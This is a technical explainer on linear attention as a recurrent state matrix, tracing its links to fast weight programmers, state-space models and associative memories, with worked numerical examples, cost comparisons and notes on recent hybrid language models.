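# Linear Attention as Fast-Weight Programming, Linear Recurrence and State-Space Duality

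## Attention, recurrent state and kinds of equivalence

Linear attention is a variant of attention, the operation transformer language models use to combine information from different positions in a text. It omits the softmax, which standard attention uses to normalise its scores. Without the softmax, the same outputs can be computed in two ways. One compares each token (a word or a piece of a word) with every token before it. The other reads the text once from left to right and updates a single fixed-size matrix at each token.

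Different research fields have different names for that matrix. Researchers who study fast weight programmers call it the weight matrix of a small network, which a second network rewrites as the input arrives. It is a hidden state to those who study recurrent networks, and the state of a linear system to those who study state-space models, a family that grew out of continuous-time dynamical systems. A result about one of these models may therefore hold for the others, but how much of it transfers depends on the kind of equivalence, which slogans tend to leave out. Dao and Gu (2024) concede in a footnote that the title *Transformers are SSMs* is an homage to an earlier paper and that their results cover only certain kinds of attention.

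### Softmax attention and its cache

A transformer represents the token at position t by a vector x_t. An attention layer multiplies x_t by three trained matrices to get a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. Queries and keys settle how much each token counts for each other token, and values are the content that the layer passes on. To produce its output at step t, the layer takes the dot product of q_t with every key up to that step, exponentiates these scores, divides them by their sum, and uses the results as weights in an average of the values:

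o_t = Σ_{s≤t} α_{t,s} v_s, where α_{t,s} = exp(q_tᵀk_s) / Σ_{r≤t} exp(q_tᵀk_r).

These two steps, exponentiating and dividing, make up the softmax. Real models also rescale the scores and run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, but neither detail matters here.

Suppose three tokens have keys k_1 = (1, 0), k_2 = (0, 1), k_3 = (0.6, 0.8) and values v_1 = (1, 0), v_2 = (0, 1), v_3 = (2, 0). If the query at step 3 is (1, 0), the scores are 1, 0 and 0.6. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33, and the output is about (1.15, 0.18). The second token contributes even though its key is at right angles to the query, because exp(0) is 1 and softmax weights never reach zero.

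The sum stops at t because a model that predicts the next token must not use later ones. During training the whole text is available at once, so the layer computes all T × T scores together. It then applies a causal mask, which sets every score for a future token to minus infinity so that the softmax gives it zero weight. The resulting weight matrix, with one row per output and one column per source token, is lower triangular.

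When the model generates text one token at a time, the layer stores past keys and values to avoid recomputing them at each step. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, write this cache as two matrices that each gain a column at every step. After t tokens the cache holds t(d_k + d_v) numbers, where d_k and d_v are the lengths of a key and a value, and the layer uses all of them to process the next query. Total work therefore grows with the square of the length of the text. But because the layer keeps every past key and value separately, a later query can still single out any one of them.

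### Recurrent state and state-space models

A recurrent network keeps a summary of fixed size. In the conventional form its hidden state is a vector h_t with the update

h_t = σ(W h_{t-1} + U x_t),

where W and U are weight matrices that training fixes and σ is a nonlinear function such as tanh. Each step costs the same however long the text is, but whatever the network is going to need from the past has to fit into h_t.

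Removing σ gives a linear recurrence, such as the one-number example h_t = 0.5 h_{t-1} + x_t. Starting from zero, the inputs 4, 2 and 1 produce the states 4, 4 and 3. The last state is 0.25 · 4 + 0.5 · 2 + 1 · 1, so each input has its own coefficient, which doesn't depend on the other inputs. With a tanh around the update, no such coefficients exist, because the effect of the first input then varies with the second. Linearity also allows training to process all positions in parallel, which the conventional network does not. Irie and Gershman note that an efficient linear network cannot perform some computations that the nonlinear one can.

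A state-space model (SSM) is a linear recurrence with a linear readout. In the general form that Dao and Gu use,

h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,  y_t = C_tᵀ h_t.

Here x_t and y_t are single numbers, h_t is a vector of length N, A_t is an N × N matrix that carries the old state forward, and the vectors B_t and C_t control writing to the state and reading from it. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) adds a term D_t x_t to the output in its description of the Mamba family of SSMs. That term sends the current input straight to the output without affecting the state, so the analysis can omit it. For an input with P channels, the model runs the same system on each channel, and the P state vectors, placed side by side, form an N × P matrix.

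In earlier SSMs, A, B and C were the same at every step, which makes the whole layer a convolution. Mamba made them depend on the current input. According to Dao and Gu, this "selective" version did much better on dense data such as language but could no longer use the convolution for efficient training. Because A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the input, the output is linear in the input only when those matrices are held fixed. Attention is similar in that queries and keys set the weights, and given the weights, the output is linear in the values. If A_t depended on h_{t-1}, however, the recurrence itself would become nonlinear.

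Several language models released in 2026 combine fixed-size states with softmax attention. According to Qwen's model card, Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers in eight identical groups, each with three layers of Gated DeltaNet (a form of linear attention) followed by one layer of full attention. Qwen says the 397-billion-parameter version repeats this pattern over 60 layers. NVIDIA (2026) describes Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as a mix of Mamba-2 layers, mixture-of-experts layers (which run only part of their weights for each token) and a few attention layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that 69 of the 93 layers in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, use linear attention. These layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) introduced.

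The layer sizes on Qwen's model card show how much memory a recurrent state can save. A full-attention layer of the 9B model has four key-value heads of dimension 256, so each token adds 2,048 numbers to its cache. A Gated DeltaNet layer has 32 value heads, each with a 128 × 128 state matrix. *Beyond K/V Caches* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2026) confirms the matrix size. These matrices hold 524,288 numbers in total at any context length, and the layer also stores a small buffer of recent inputs. Excluding that buffer, the two layers store the same amount at 256 tokens. At the model's native context length of 262,144 tokens, the attention layer stores 1,024 times as much.

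### Outer products and rank

The matrices in these layers are built from outer products. The outer product of a value v and a key k is the matrix v kᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of v times the j-th entry of k. For the third token above, v_3 k_3ᵀ is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1.2, 1.6) and (0, 0). Multiplying it by a vector q gives v_3 (k_3ᵀq), the value scaled by the dot product of key and query. With q = k_3, which has length 1, the result is v_3. With q = (1, 0), it is 0.6 · v_3 = (1.2, 0). The matrix thus stores a key-value pair, and multiplying it by a query retrieves the value in proportion to how well the query matches the key.

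The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can output. The matrix v_3 k_3ᵀ maps every q to a multiple of v_3, so its rank is 1, as is the rank of any outer product of nonzero vectors. The first two tokens give v_1 k_1ᵀ, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and v_2 k_2ᵀ, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum is the identity matrix, which has rank 2. Adding v_3 k_3ᵀ cannot raise the rank, because a 2 × 2 matrix has rank at most 2. In general, a sum of n outer products has rank at most n, and a d_v × d_k matrix has rank at most the smaller of d_v and d_k.

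The same bound applies to tables indexed by tokens. For a text of T tokens, the raw scores q_tᵀk_s form a T × T matrix. This matrix is the product of a T × d_k matrix and a d_k × T matrix, so its rank is at most d_k, even when T is in the thousands. A small state can reproduce a low-rank table like this, but the exponential in the softmax generally makes the table no longer low-rank.

### Three grades of equivalence

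Statements of the form "this layer is really that layer" come in three strengths.

An exact identity holds when two formulas give the same output for every input and every setting of the weights. Unrolling a linear recurrence is the standard case. Substituting the SSM update into itself until the initial zero state is reached gives, as Dao and Gu show,

y_t = Σ_{s≤t} C_tᵀ A_t A_{t-1} ⋯ A_{s+1} B_s x_s,

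with no A factors in the term s = t. This is a weighted sum over past tokens, like attention, although nothing forces the weights to be positive or to add up to 1. Any statement about the function carries across. Suppose every A_t at least halves the length of the vector it multiplies. Then the recurrent form loses all but a thousandth of what it stored ten steps earlier, and the weight on a token ten steps back in the unrolled sum has shrunk by the same factor. If the two forms also share their parameters, their gradients agree, so in exact arithmetic training would take both along the same path.

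The unrolled form and the recurrence produce the same outputs but differ in running time. The unrolled form takes time quadratic in the sequence length and the recurrence takes linear time, though Dao and Gu point out that the quadratic form can still be faster on short sequences because it suits the hardware. Equal outputs also don't imply the same intermediate quantities. The unrolled form never computes h_t, so an experiment that edits h_t needs a separate argument before its results can be interpreted in terms of attention.

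An asymptotic equivalence holds only in a limit, and statements cross it with an error attached. Random features that approach softmax attention are the example here. Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, start from the fact that

exp(qᵀk) = E[ exp(ωᵀq − ‖q‖²/2) · exp(ωᵀk − ‖k‖²/2) ],

where E is the average over random vectors ω from a standard normal distribution. One factor involves only the query and the other only the key. Drawing m such vectors therefore gives a feature map φ, a function applied to queries and keys separately, for which φ(q)ᵀφ(k) estimates the exponentiated score. The estimate is right on average, and its mean squared error falls as 1/m.

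A close approximation can require a large m. By their formula, the mean squared error relative to the square of the true value is (exp(‖q + k‖²) − 1)/m. For the query (1, 0) and the key k_1 = (1, 0) this is about 53.6/m, so a typical error of 10 percent takes about 5,360 random features, even though the vectors have only two entries. Refinements in the same paper reduce the error but do not remove it. Convergence in the limit also does not guarantee a good approximation at finite m. An older feature map built from sines and cosines converges to the same softmax scores, but Choromanski and colleagues prove that its error grows without bound as the true score approaches zero, and they found that it could prevent training altogether. Irie and Gershman write that such approximations of softmax do not perform well in practice.

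A constructive equivalence is weaker in a different way, because it establishes only that some choice of weights makes one model act as another. In the best-known case, the weights make a linear attention layer take a step of gradient descent on examples in its input. Suppose the input lists pairs (x_i, y_i) and then a new x, whose y the layer must predict with a linear map W. One gradient step on the squared error ½ Σ ‖y_i − W x_i‖², from W = 0 with step size η, gives W = η Σ y_i x_iᵀ. The prediction is then η Σ y_i (x_iᵀx), which is exactly linear attention with keys x_i, values η y_i and query x.

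This proves that the layer can carry out such a step. Whether any trained layer does so is an empirical question, which *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) tested by training a single linear attention layer on regression problems and comparing it with the constructed one. The two layers gave closely matching predictions, including on inputs unlike the training data, where both got worse. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for one such layer in its regression setting, the training loss is lowest exactly when the layer's predictor is the one-step solution. This result is much stronger than a construction, but it still covers only one layer and one kind of task. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that analyses of this type assume linear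 regression and tokens that already join each x_i to its y_i, and that practical transformers use softmax attention.

The grades of equivalence are easy to confuse because the same words can describe two of them. Adding v_t k_tᵀ to a matrix S is exactly a gradient descent step of size 1 on −v_tᵀ S k_t. This holds for every linear attention layer with this update, trained or untrained. The claim that a language model fits a regression to the examples in its prompt also requires the keys and values to encode those examples in the right way, and only evidence about the trained model can show that they do.

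## How causal linear attention becomes a running matrix

The identity between linear attention and a running matrix is exact, and a few lines of matrix algebra prove it. Removing the exponential and the division from the softmax formula leaves a sum of past values, each weighted by the plain dot product of its key with the query:

o_t = Σ_{s≤t} v_s (k_sᵀ q_t).

A layer that computes this formula as written still compares the query with every earlier key, so it needs its cache. Doing the multiplications in a different order avoids both the comparisons and the cache.

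### Regrouping the sum

Matrix multiplication is associative, so in each term of the sum

v_s (k_sᵀ q_t) = (v_s k_sᵀ) q_t.

On the right, the outer product of value and key multiplies the query. Every term now ends in the same q_t, which can therefore come out of the sum:

o_t = (Σ_{s≤t} v_s k_sᵀ) q_t = S_t q_t.

The state matrix S_t contains no query. It differs from S_{t-1} only by the newest term, which gives the recurrence

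S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ, with S_0 = 0.

At each token, the layer adds the outer product of the key and value to a running matrix and multiplies the updated matrix by the query. It can then discard the key and value.

The causal mask makes this a recurrence. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas et al., 2020) begins with unmasked attention. Without softmax, the outputs are (QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV), where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and every position uses the same matrix KᵀV. A mask changes the entries of QKᵀ before they are multiplied by V, so the product can no longer be regrouped this way. Each position then needs a sum over its own past, and a running total gives all of these sums in one pass.

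In softmax attention, the query q_t cannot be taken out of the sum in the same way. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) attributes this to the exponential, which couples the query to the key, so exp(k_sᵀ q_t) is not a product with q_t as its last factor.

### The three-token example

The three tokens from the previous section have keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0). For the query (1, 0) at step 3, the attention route computes the scores 1, 0 and 0.6 and adds up the weighted values:

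1 · (1, 0) + 0 · (0, 1) + 0.6 · (2, 0) = (2.2, 0).

The recurrent route never computes a score. Written row by row, its states are

S_1 = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], S_2 = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], S_3 = [[2.2, 1.6], [0, 1]],

and S_3 times (1, 0) is the first column of S_3, which is (2.2, 0) again. The second token contributes nothing here, whereas the softmax gave it a weight of 0.18. For the query (0, 1), the scores would be 0, 1 and 0.8 and the output (1.6, 1), which is the second column of S_3.

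### Feature map and normaliser

The output (2.2, 0) is larger than any stored value, because the weights 1, 0 and 0.6 add up to 1.6. Softmax weights always add up to 1. Linear attention can have this property too if it divides by the sum of its scores, and it can use scores other than the raw dot product if they have the form φ(k)ᵀφ(q) for some feature map φ. The same regrouping then works above and below the fraction line:

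o_t = S_t φ(q_t) / (z_tᵀ φ(q_t)), where S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t φ(k_t)ᵀ and z_t = z_{t-1} + φ(k_t).

The normaliser z_t is a running sum of transformed keys. If φ produces r features, the layer carries r(d_v + 1) numbers from step to step. In the example, where φ leaves its input unchanged, z_3 is (1.6, 1.8). Its dot product with the query is 1.6, so the normalised output is (2.2, 0)/1.6 = (1.375, 0).

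Dividing by a sum of scores is only safe if the sum is positive, and a sum of raw dot products can be zero or negative. For the query (0.9, −0.8), the three scores are 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1, which add up to zero, so the output is undefined. For the query (1, −1), the scores add up to −0.2 and the output is (−3, 5), even though every entry of the stored values is between 0 and 2.

Katharopoulos and colleagues avoided this by making every feature positive. Their map, elu(x) + 1, is applied to each entry separately and returns x + 1 for positive x and exp(x) otherwise. They preferred it to setting negative entries to zero, because the gradient would then be zero for those entries and the layer could not learn from them.

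In the example, making the features positive also makes the attention weights less selective. The map sends the query (1, 0) to (2, 1) and the keys to (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.6, 1.8), so the scores are 5, 4 and 5. The third key scores the same as the first, which matches the query exactly, and the second key scores almost as high despite being at right angles to the query. After division by 14, the output is about (1.07, 0.29). Softmax gave the three tokens weights of 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33, while this map gives them 0.36, 0.29 and 0.36, so its output is much closer to a plain mean of everything stored.

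Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026), in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, rewrite the normalised output as a gate. If the earlier tokens' scores for the current query add up to D and the newest token's score is c, the output is D/(D + c) times what the same query would have retrieved one step earlier, plus c/(D + c) times the new value. With the raw dot products of the example, D is 1 and c is 0.6. The earlier answer (1, 0) gets a weight of 0.625 and the new value (2, 0) a weight of 0.375, which again gives (1.375, 0). If all scores are about equal, the newest of 1,000 tokens has a weight of about one thousandth. The gate applies only when the query retrieves from S_t, so the update of S_t remains plain addition.

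Mongaras and Larson tested how much the exact denominator matters by training language models of about 300 million parameters. They kept the exponential scores but divided the summed values by the norm of the resulting vector instead of by the sum of the scores. On three text datasets, the loss curves followed those of ordinary softmax attention, which suggests that the denominator mainly keeps the output at a stable size. Irie and Gershman also write that recent extensions of linear attention omit it.

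The evidence is less favourable for the purely additive update. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, ran a model with this update over long Wikipedia articles and carried its state from one training segment to the next. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) was above 260, while a comparable model with a modified update reached 29.4. Removing the normaliser from the additive model raised its perplexity above 1,600, so the normaliser helped but did not make up for a matrix that only accumulates.

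### Why the feature map has to be finite

The state has one column per feature, so a feature map is only useful here if it produces finitely many. The exponential does have a feature map of the right form, but an infinite one. Its power series is

exp(qᵀk) = 1 + qᵀk + (qᵀk)²/2! + (qᵀk)³/3! + …,

and each power is itself a dot product of transformed vectors. For the square, the transformed vector lists all products of two entries of the original, and for the n-th power all products of n entries, which makes dⁿ features. *GatedFWA* (2025) constructs the feature map for the exponential in this way, and the dot product of two such infinite vectors recovers the exponential exactly.

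Mongaras and Larson read the series as a sum of recurrent networks. The term of order n has its own state of dⁿ × d_v numbers and its own additive update. The first-order term alone is linear attention without a feature map. With d = d_v = 128, the first-order state holds 16,384 numbers, the second-order state about 2.1 million, and the third-order state about 268 million.

A few terms can be enough when the scores are small. In the example, 1 + x + x²/2 turns the scores 1, 0 and 0.6 into 2.5, 1 and 1.78, and the normalised output is (1.15, 0.19), compared with (1.15, 0.18) for the softmax. But the approximation fails at the large scores that make attention most selective. At a score of 10, the three terms add up to 61, while the exponential is about 22,026.

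No feature map with finitely many features can reproduce the exponentiated scores exactly for all queries and keys. Suppose the queries and keys are single numbers that each run through 0, 1, …, T − 1. The table of exponentiated scores then has entries exp(ts) = (exp(t))^s. This is a Vandermonde matrix, in which each row lists the successive powers of a different number, so it has full rank T. A feature map with r features can only produce a table of rank r or less, so it cannot reproduce this one when T exceeds r.

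The title *Transformers are RNNs* holds for softmax attention only in theory. Katharopoulos and colleagues write that their recurrent form can represent any transformer, including those with softmax, but they call the exact softmax version infeasible because its feature map is infinite-dimensional. Computing softmax attention exactly therefore requires either an infinite matrix or a cache that grows with the text.

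Other scores have exact finite maps. The squared dot product (qᵀk)² needs at most d² features and is never negative, so the sum of scores in the denominator is positive whenever at least one score is nonzero. Ghriss and Chakraborty build their feature maps from this case. Because of the squaring, a key pointing directly away from the query scores as high as one that matches it.

### What each order costs

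With d_k = d_v = 128, the state matrix of one head has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries at every step, not counting the normaliser, which would add 128 numbers. This size is realistic, since codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes one 128 × 128 matrix in place of a per-token cache. A cache for a head with the same dimensions grows by 256 numbers per token and reaches the same size at 64 tokens.

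Softmax models can shrink their cache by letting several query heads share keys and values, which is why the break-even point for the Qwen model in the previous section came later, at 256 tokens. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) points out that sharing reduces the cache only by a constant factor.

The multiplication counts follow a similar pattern. At step t, the attention route needs 128t multiplications to compute the scores and another 128t to weight the values. The recurrent route needs 16,384 to form the outer product and 16,384 to read the result at every step. The two routes need the same number at step 128, and their running totals are equal after 255 tokens. Over a text of 262,144 tokens, the attention route needs about 1,024 times as many multiplications in total.

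On graphics processors, this crossover comes at longer sequences, which favours the attention route. calwoo, in *Linear Attention, Chunkwise Training, and Neural Memory*, notes that a rank-one update does little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves, so memory speed limits the processor. Practical training code therefore uses attention within short chunks of text and the recurrence between them. Ghriss and Chakraborty measured speed with one of their squared feature maps, whose state is larger than the plain one. The version with a running state matched its quadratic counterpart near 16,000 tokens and was faster by 32,000. At 131,000 tokens it processed text about eleven times as fast as FlashAttention-2, a highly optimised implementation of softmax attention.

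Training raises a further problem. Automatic differentiation would normally store every intermediate state, which here means 16,384 numbers per token per head and wipes out the saving. Katharopoulos and colleagues showed that this is unnecessary. Let g_t be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the unnormalised output o_t = S_t q_t. The gradient for the query is S_tᵀ g_t, which a second forward pass can compute while it rebuilds S_t. The gradients for keys and values depend on all later positions, through the matrix

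R_s = Σ_{t≥s} g_t q_tᵀ.

The gradient for v_s is R_s k_s, and the gradient for k_s is R_sᵀ v_s. R_s is a running sum of outer products from the end of the text to the beginning, so the backward pass has the same form as linear attention in reverse. It takes linear time and needs only one such matrix in memory at a time.

### What the state keeps and what it loses

The answer to a query q is S_t q, so the state matrix S_t determines the answer to every query. The answers also determine the matrix, because the queries (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on return its columns. Later tokens only add to the matrix. Two texts that lead to the same S_t will therefore produce the same outputs from this layer for any continuation with the same queries, keys and values.

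The state S_2 does not determine which key-value pairs the layer read. If u1 and u2 are any two orthogonal unit vectors in two dimensions, storing u1 under the key u1 and u2 under the key u2 gives the state u1 u1ᵀ + u2 u2ᵀ, which is always the identity matrix. The first two tokens of the example are one such choice. Another is (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), whose outer products [[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] and [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]] also sum to the identity.

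For the query (1, 0), linear attention returns (1, 0) for both histories, while a softmax layer returns about (0.73, 0.27) for the first pair of tokens and about (0.32, 0.76) for the second.

The state does not record how many tokens produced it. In the example, S_3 came from three tokens, but two could produce the same matrix: one with key (1, 0) and value (2.2, 0), and one with key (0, 1) and value (1.6, 1). The state does not record the order of the tokens either, since addition gives the same sum in any order. In general, if the columns of V and K now hold the values and keys, then S = VKᵀ, and replacing V by VG and K by K(G⁻¹)ᵀ leaves S unchanged for any invertible matrix G. Even a single token is ambiguous, because doubling its value and halving its key gives the same S.

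A normaliser adds some information because it stores the sum of the keys. That sum is (1, 1) for the first pair of tokens above and (−0.2, 1.4) for the second, so it distinguishes the two pairs. But different sets of tokens can still have the same matrix and the same sum of keys. For example, if there is no feature map and each of the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is stored under itself, rotating all three by any angle about the line through the origin and (1, 1, 1) changes neither the matrix nor the sum.

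Knowledge from outside the matrix can make up for some of this. For example, someone who knows that the keys were (1, 0) and (0, 1) can read both values off S_2 exactly. How well this works with many overlapping keys depends on memory capacity, which is easier to ask about when S_t is viewed as fast weights.

Linear attention that keeps its full cache gives the same outputs as the recurrent form, so it cannot use the separate key-value pairs either. The recurrent form therefore does not cause the loss. Irie and Gershman conclude that, without the softmax, a memory that grows without limit is no more powerful than a matrix of fixed size.

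### The 2020 linear transformer and its successors

The algebra is older than the transformer. Irie and Gershman trace it to a 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues and to 1964 work by Aizerman and colleagues on the perceptron, an early trainable classifier. A perceptron makes the same predictions whether it stores one weight vector or stores its training examples and compares each new input with them. *Transformers are RNNs* applied the idea to transformers with a feature map and a normaliser, worked out the gradients, and tested whether such models could learn anything useful.

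Linear attention models did about as well as softmax models at generating images. Katharopoulos and colleagues trained both kinds to generate pictures pixel by pixel and scored them in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one pixel value, where lower is better. On handwritten digits, the linear model scored 0.644 and the softmax model 0.621. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the linear model did better, scoring 3.40 against 3.47. However, each model trained for one week on one GPU, and the linear model made three times as many passes over the data in that time.

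The speedup of up to 4,000 times reported in the paper's abstract comes from CIFAR-10, where the linear model generated 17.85 images per second and the softmax model 0.004. But the softmax model recomputed all its keys and values for every new pixel. In an appendix, Katharopoulos and colleagues add a softmax model with a cache, which generated 0.32 images per second and reduced the linear model's advantage to a factor of about 56. Much of the remaining advantage came from generating many images at once, which the linear model's small state allows. For a single image on a GPU, the linear model took 61.3 seconds and the cached softmax model 70.4.

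The linear model did less well on speech recognition, where it got 8.08 percent of phonemes wrong, compared with 10.94 for a conventional recurrent network and 5.12 for softmax attention. Softmax attention also did better at language modelling. Schlag and colleagues trained models of about 40 million parameters on the WikiText-103 dataset and measured a test perplexity of 38.3 for linear attention and 34.1 for softmax. With about 90 million parameters, the figures were 33.0 and 29.6.

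Later designs keep the fixed-size matrix and the linear read, but they let old content fade or correct what the matrix already returns for a key before writing to it. Many also drop the normaliser, which removes the need for positive features. Irie and Gershman now recommend a smooth activation function whose output can be slightly negative, followed by rescaling to length 1. The larger models, such as the Qwen and Kimi models in the previous section, also keep some softmax layers.

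Those changes have closed the gap to softmax. Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi Linear, a hybrid of this kind, outperformed full attention in matched comparisons on short and long texts and in reinforcement learning. *Exact Linear Attention* cites 1.84 milliseconds per generated token for Kimi Linear at a context of one million tokens, compared with 11.48 milliseconds for a softmax model with a compressed cache. Raschka describes Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi (2026), as essentially a scaled-up production version of the same design.

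The choice of update rule still makes a measurable difference. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026) compares two current rules in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Gated DeltaNet decays each head's whole matrix at one rate, while Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate rate for each row. Switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points.

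## The state matrix as fast weights and how much it can store

A linear layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix. In o_t = S_t q_t, the state matrix S_t multiplies the query q_t, so S_t is the weight matrix of a one-layer network whose input is the query. Researchers call the entries of S_t fast weights because they change at every token, whereas ordinary weights stay fixed after training. The slow weights are the trained matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. They form a second network that programs the first, and Irie and Gershman call the whole system a fast weight programmer.

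The number of key-value pairs a fixed-size matrix can hold before they corrupt one another depends on what the layer has to retrieve. The usual answer is d, the length of a key, which is correct if the layer must return stored values exactly, but the matrix can hold many more pairs if the layer only has to identify the right item in a known list.

### Schmidhuber's two networks

The idea of learning to control fast weights dates from the early 1990s. In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) connected two feedforward networks, neither of which keeps memory in its activations. The first network computes changes to the second network's weights at every step, and those weights carry information forward in time. The journal version is *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992).

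The slow network has to specify a change for every fast weight. With one output per weight, a fast layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs requires 16,384 slow outputs. Schmidhuber's alternative gives the slow network one output for each input unit of the fast layer, which he called the FROM group, and one for each output unit, the TO group. The change to each weight is the product of its FROM and TO activations, so the full update is an outer product and needs only 256 slow outputs.

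Schmidhuber's experiments were tiny. In one task, the output had to switch on when event B occurred for the first time since the last event A, with arbitrary delays in between. The system learned this within 300 time steps with one slow output per fast weight, and within 800 with the outer product. But the fast network had only three inputs and one output, so the outer product needed four slow outputs to control three weights, one more than the other version. In the other task, the system had to remember which of three slots a driver had parked in, and Schmidhuber reported results only for the version with one output per weight. The paper introduced the outer-product update that linear attention uses, but it reported no results for that update on a network large enough for it to reduce the number of slow outputs.

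Fast weights were motivated partly by storage, since a network usually has many more weights than units. Irie and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Learning to Control Rapidly Changing Synaptic Connections*, compare the d² changing numbers in a fast-weight layer with the d in a conventional recurrent layer. For inputs and outputs of length 128, a conventional recurrent layer has two trained 128 × 128 matrices and a state of 128 numbers. A fast-weight layer whose slow net produces only keys and values also has two such matrices, and so the same 32,768 trained weights, but its state has 16,384 numbers.

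Training required a lot of memory. One of the two gradient methods in the 1991 paper stores a running number for every pairing of a slow weight with a fast weight, which would be about 537 million numbers for the layer just described. The backward pass from the previous section needs only one additional 128 × 128 matrix.

Fast-changing weights predate Schmidhuber's 1991 work. Irie and Gershman cite proposals by von der Malsburg in 1981 and by Hinton and Plaut in 1987, who gave each connection a slow and a fast weight with different learning rates. Irie and Gershman credit Schmidhuber with having the slow network learn by gradient descent how to change the fast weights.

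### Matching the equations

Schlag and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, wrote the old system and linear attention in a common notation. Adapted to the notation used here, the correspondence is:

| Role | Fast weight system of 1991–92 | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Slow weights | W_a, W_b | W_v, W_k, W_q |
| Content to store | a_t = W_a x_t (TO) | v_t = W_v x_t (value) |
| Address to store it under | b_t = W_b x_t (FROM) | k_t = W_k x_t (key) |
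| Write | F_t = σ(F_{t-1} + a_t b_tᵀ) | S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ |
| Read | y_t = F_t x_t | o_t = S_t q_t, with q_t = W_q x_t |

If σ leaves its input unchanged, the two write steps are the same. But in the 1991 experiments, σ was a steep logistic function that kept every fast weight between 0 and 1. With the same steepness, the three-token example gives a final matrix of roughly [[1, 1], [0, 1]], whereas plain addition gives [[2.2, 1.6], [0, 1]]. The top left entry is already close to 1 after the first token, so adding 1.2 at the third token hardly changes it. Because the effect of each write depends on earlier writes, the matrix is no longer a sum with one term per token, and the exact identity with attention no longer holds.

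The old system also has no separate query, because the fast network receives x_t itself. Irie and Schmidhuber note that the query projection in fast weight programmers comes from transformers, as do the words "key" and "value". In the plain layer, a system without queries can compute the same scores by using W_qᵀW_k x_s as its key, because (W_k x_s)ᵀ(W_q x_t) equals (W_qᵀW_k x_s)ᵀx_t. But that key is as long as x_t, so if x_t has 4,096 entries and the separate queries and keys have 128, the query projection makes the state 32 times smaller. With a nonlinear feature map, the two projections can no longer be merged in this way.

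The order of operations can differ too. In the 1991 paper, the network computes the output before it updates the weights, so a token cannot retrieve what it has just written. With this order, the query (1, 0) at step 3 of the example would read S_2 and return (1, 0) instead of (2.2, 0). Schlag and colleagues' version updates the weights first, as linear attention does.

The 1991 system has no normaliser, so Irie and Gershman call its additive form an unnormalised linear transformer. Recent models have also dropped the normaliser, which makes them closer to the 1991 system in this respect than the 2020 linear transformer was.

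Irie and Gershman's primer uses the correspondence to sort current models by their update rule. Before each write, RetNet multiplies the old matrix by a constant, Mamba-2 multiplies it by a number that depends on the input, and Gated Linear Attention multiplies each row by its own rate. DeltaNet skips this multiplication and writes with the error-correcting delta rule. The primer also lists a loss function for each rule on which the update is a gradient step. Their definition of a fast weight programmer is broader than these models, since the slow and fast networks could each have several layers and the update need not be an outer product. They find the outer product more practical than other ways of generating a large weight matrix because the slow network has to produce only two short vectors.

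### Memories for given patterns

The matrix is older than either network. Kohonen (1972) analysed a memory that stores pairs of patterns as a sum of outer products, which he called a correlation matrix memory. Irie and Gershman trace related designs to Steinbuch and Piske in 1963 and to Willshaw and colleagues in 1969. Kohonen also described the main properties of retrieval: recall is perfect in the ideal case, and keys that are not orthogonal cause crosstalk, which can have the same sign as the stored data or the opposite sign.

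In these memories, someone supplies the patterns and a fixed rule associates them. Schlag and colleagues consider the 1991 system novel because its slow network learns which patterns to store and under which keys. They contrast it in the same way with Smolensky's 1990 tensor product representations, which use outer products to bind variables to values but assume that the structure is known in advance.

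Whether keys are given or learned matters for capacity. A theorem about given keys applies to keys of a certain kind, such as random ones. Training can produce keys that interfere less than those, within the limits of the layer's dimension, or keys that interfere more.

### Interference between stored pairs

Suppose the memory holds n pairs and every key has length 1. Querying it with one of the stored keys, k_i, gives

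S k_i = Σ_j v_j (k_jᵀk_i) = v_i + Σ_{j≠i} (k_jᵀk_i) v_j.

The first term is the value paired with the key. The sum is interference from every other value, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the query.

In the running example, the query (1, 0) equals k_1, so the correct answer is v_1 = (1, 0), but the layer returns (2.2, 0). The extra 1.2, which is larger than the correct value of 1, is interference from the third token, whose key has a dot product of 0.6 with the query and whose value is (2, 0). If the third key were (−0.6, 0.8), the interference would be −1.2 and the output would be (−0.2, 0), which is Kohonen's case of opposite sign.

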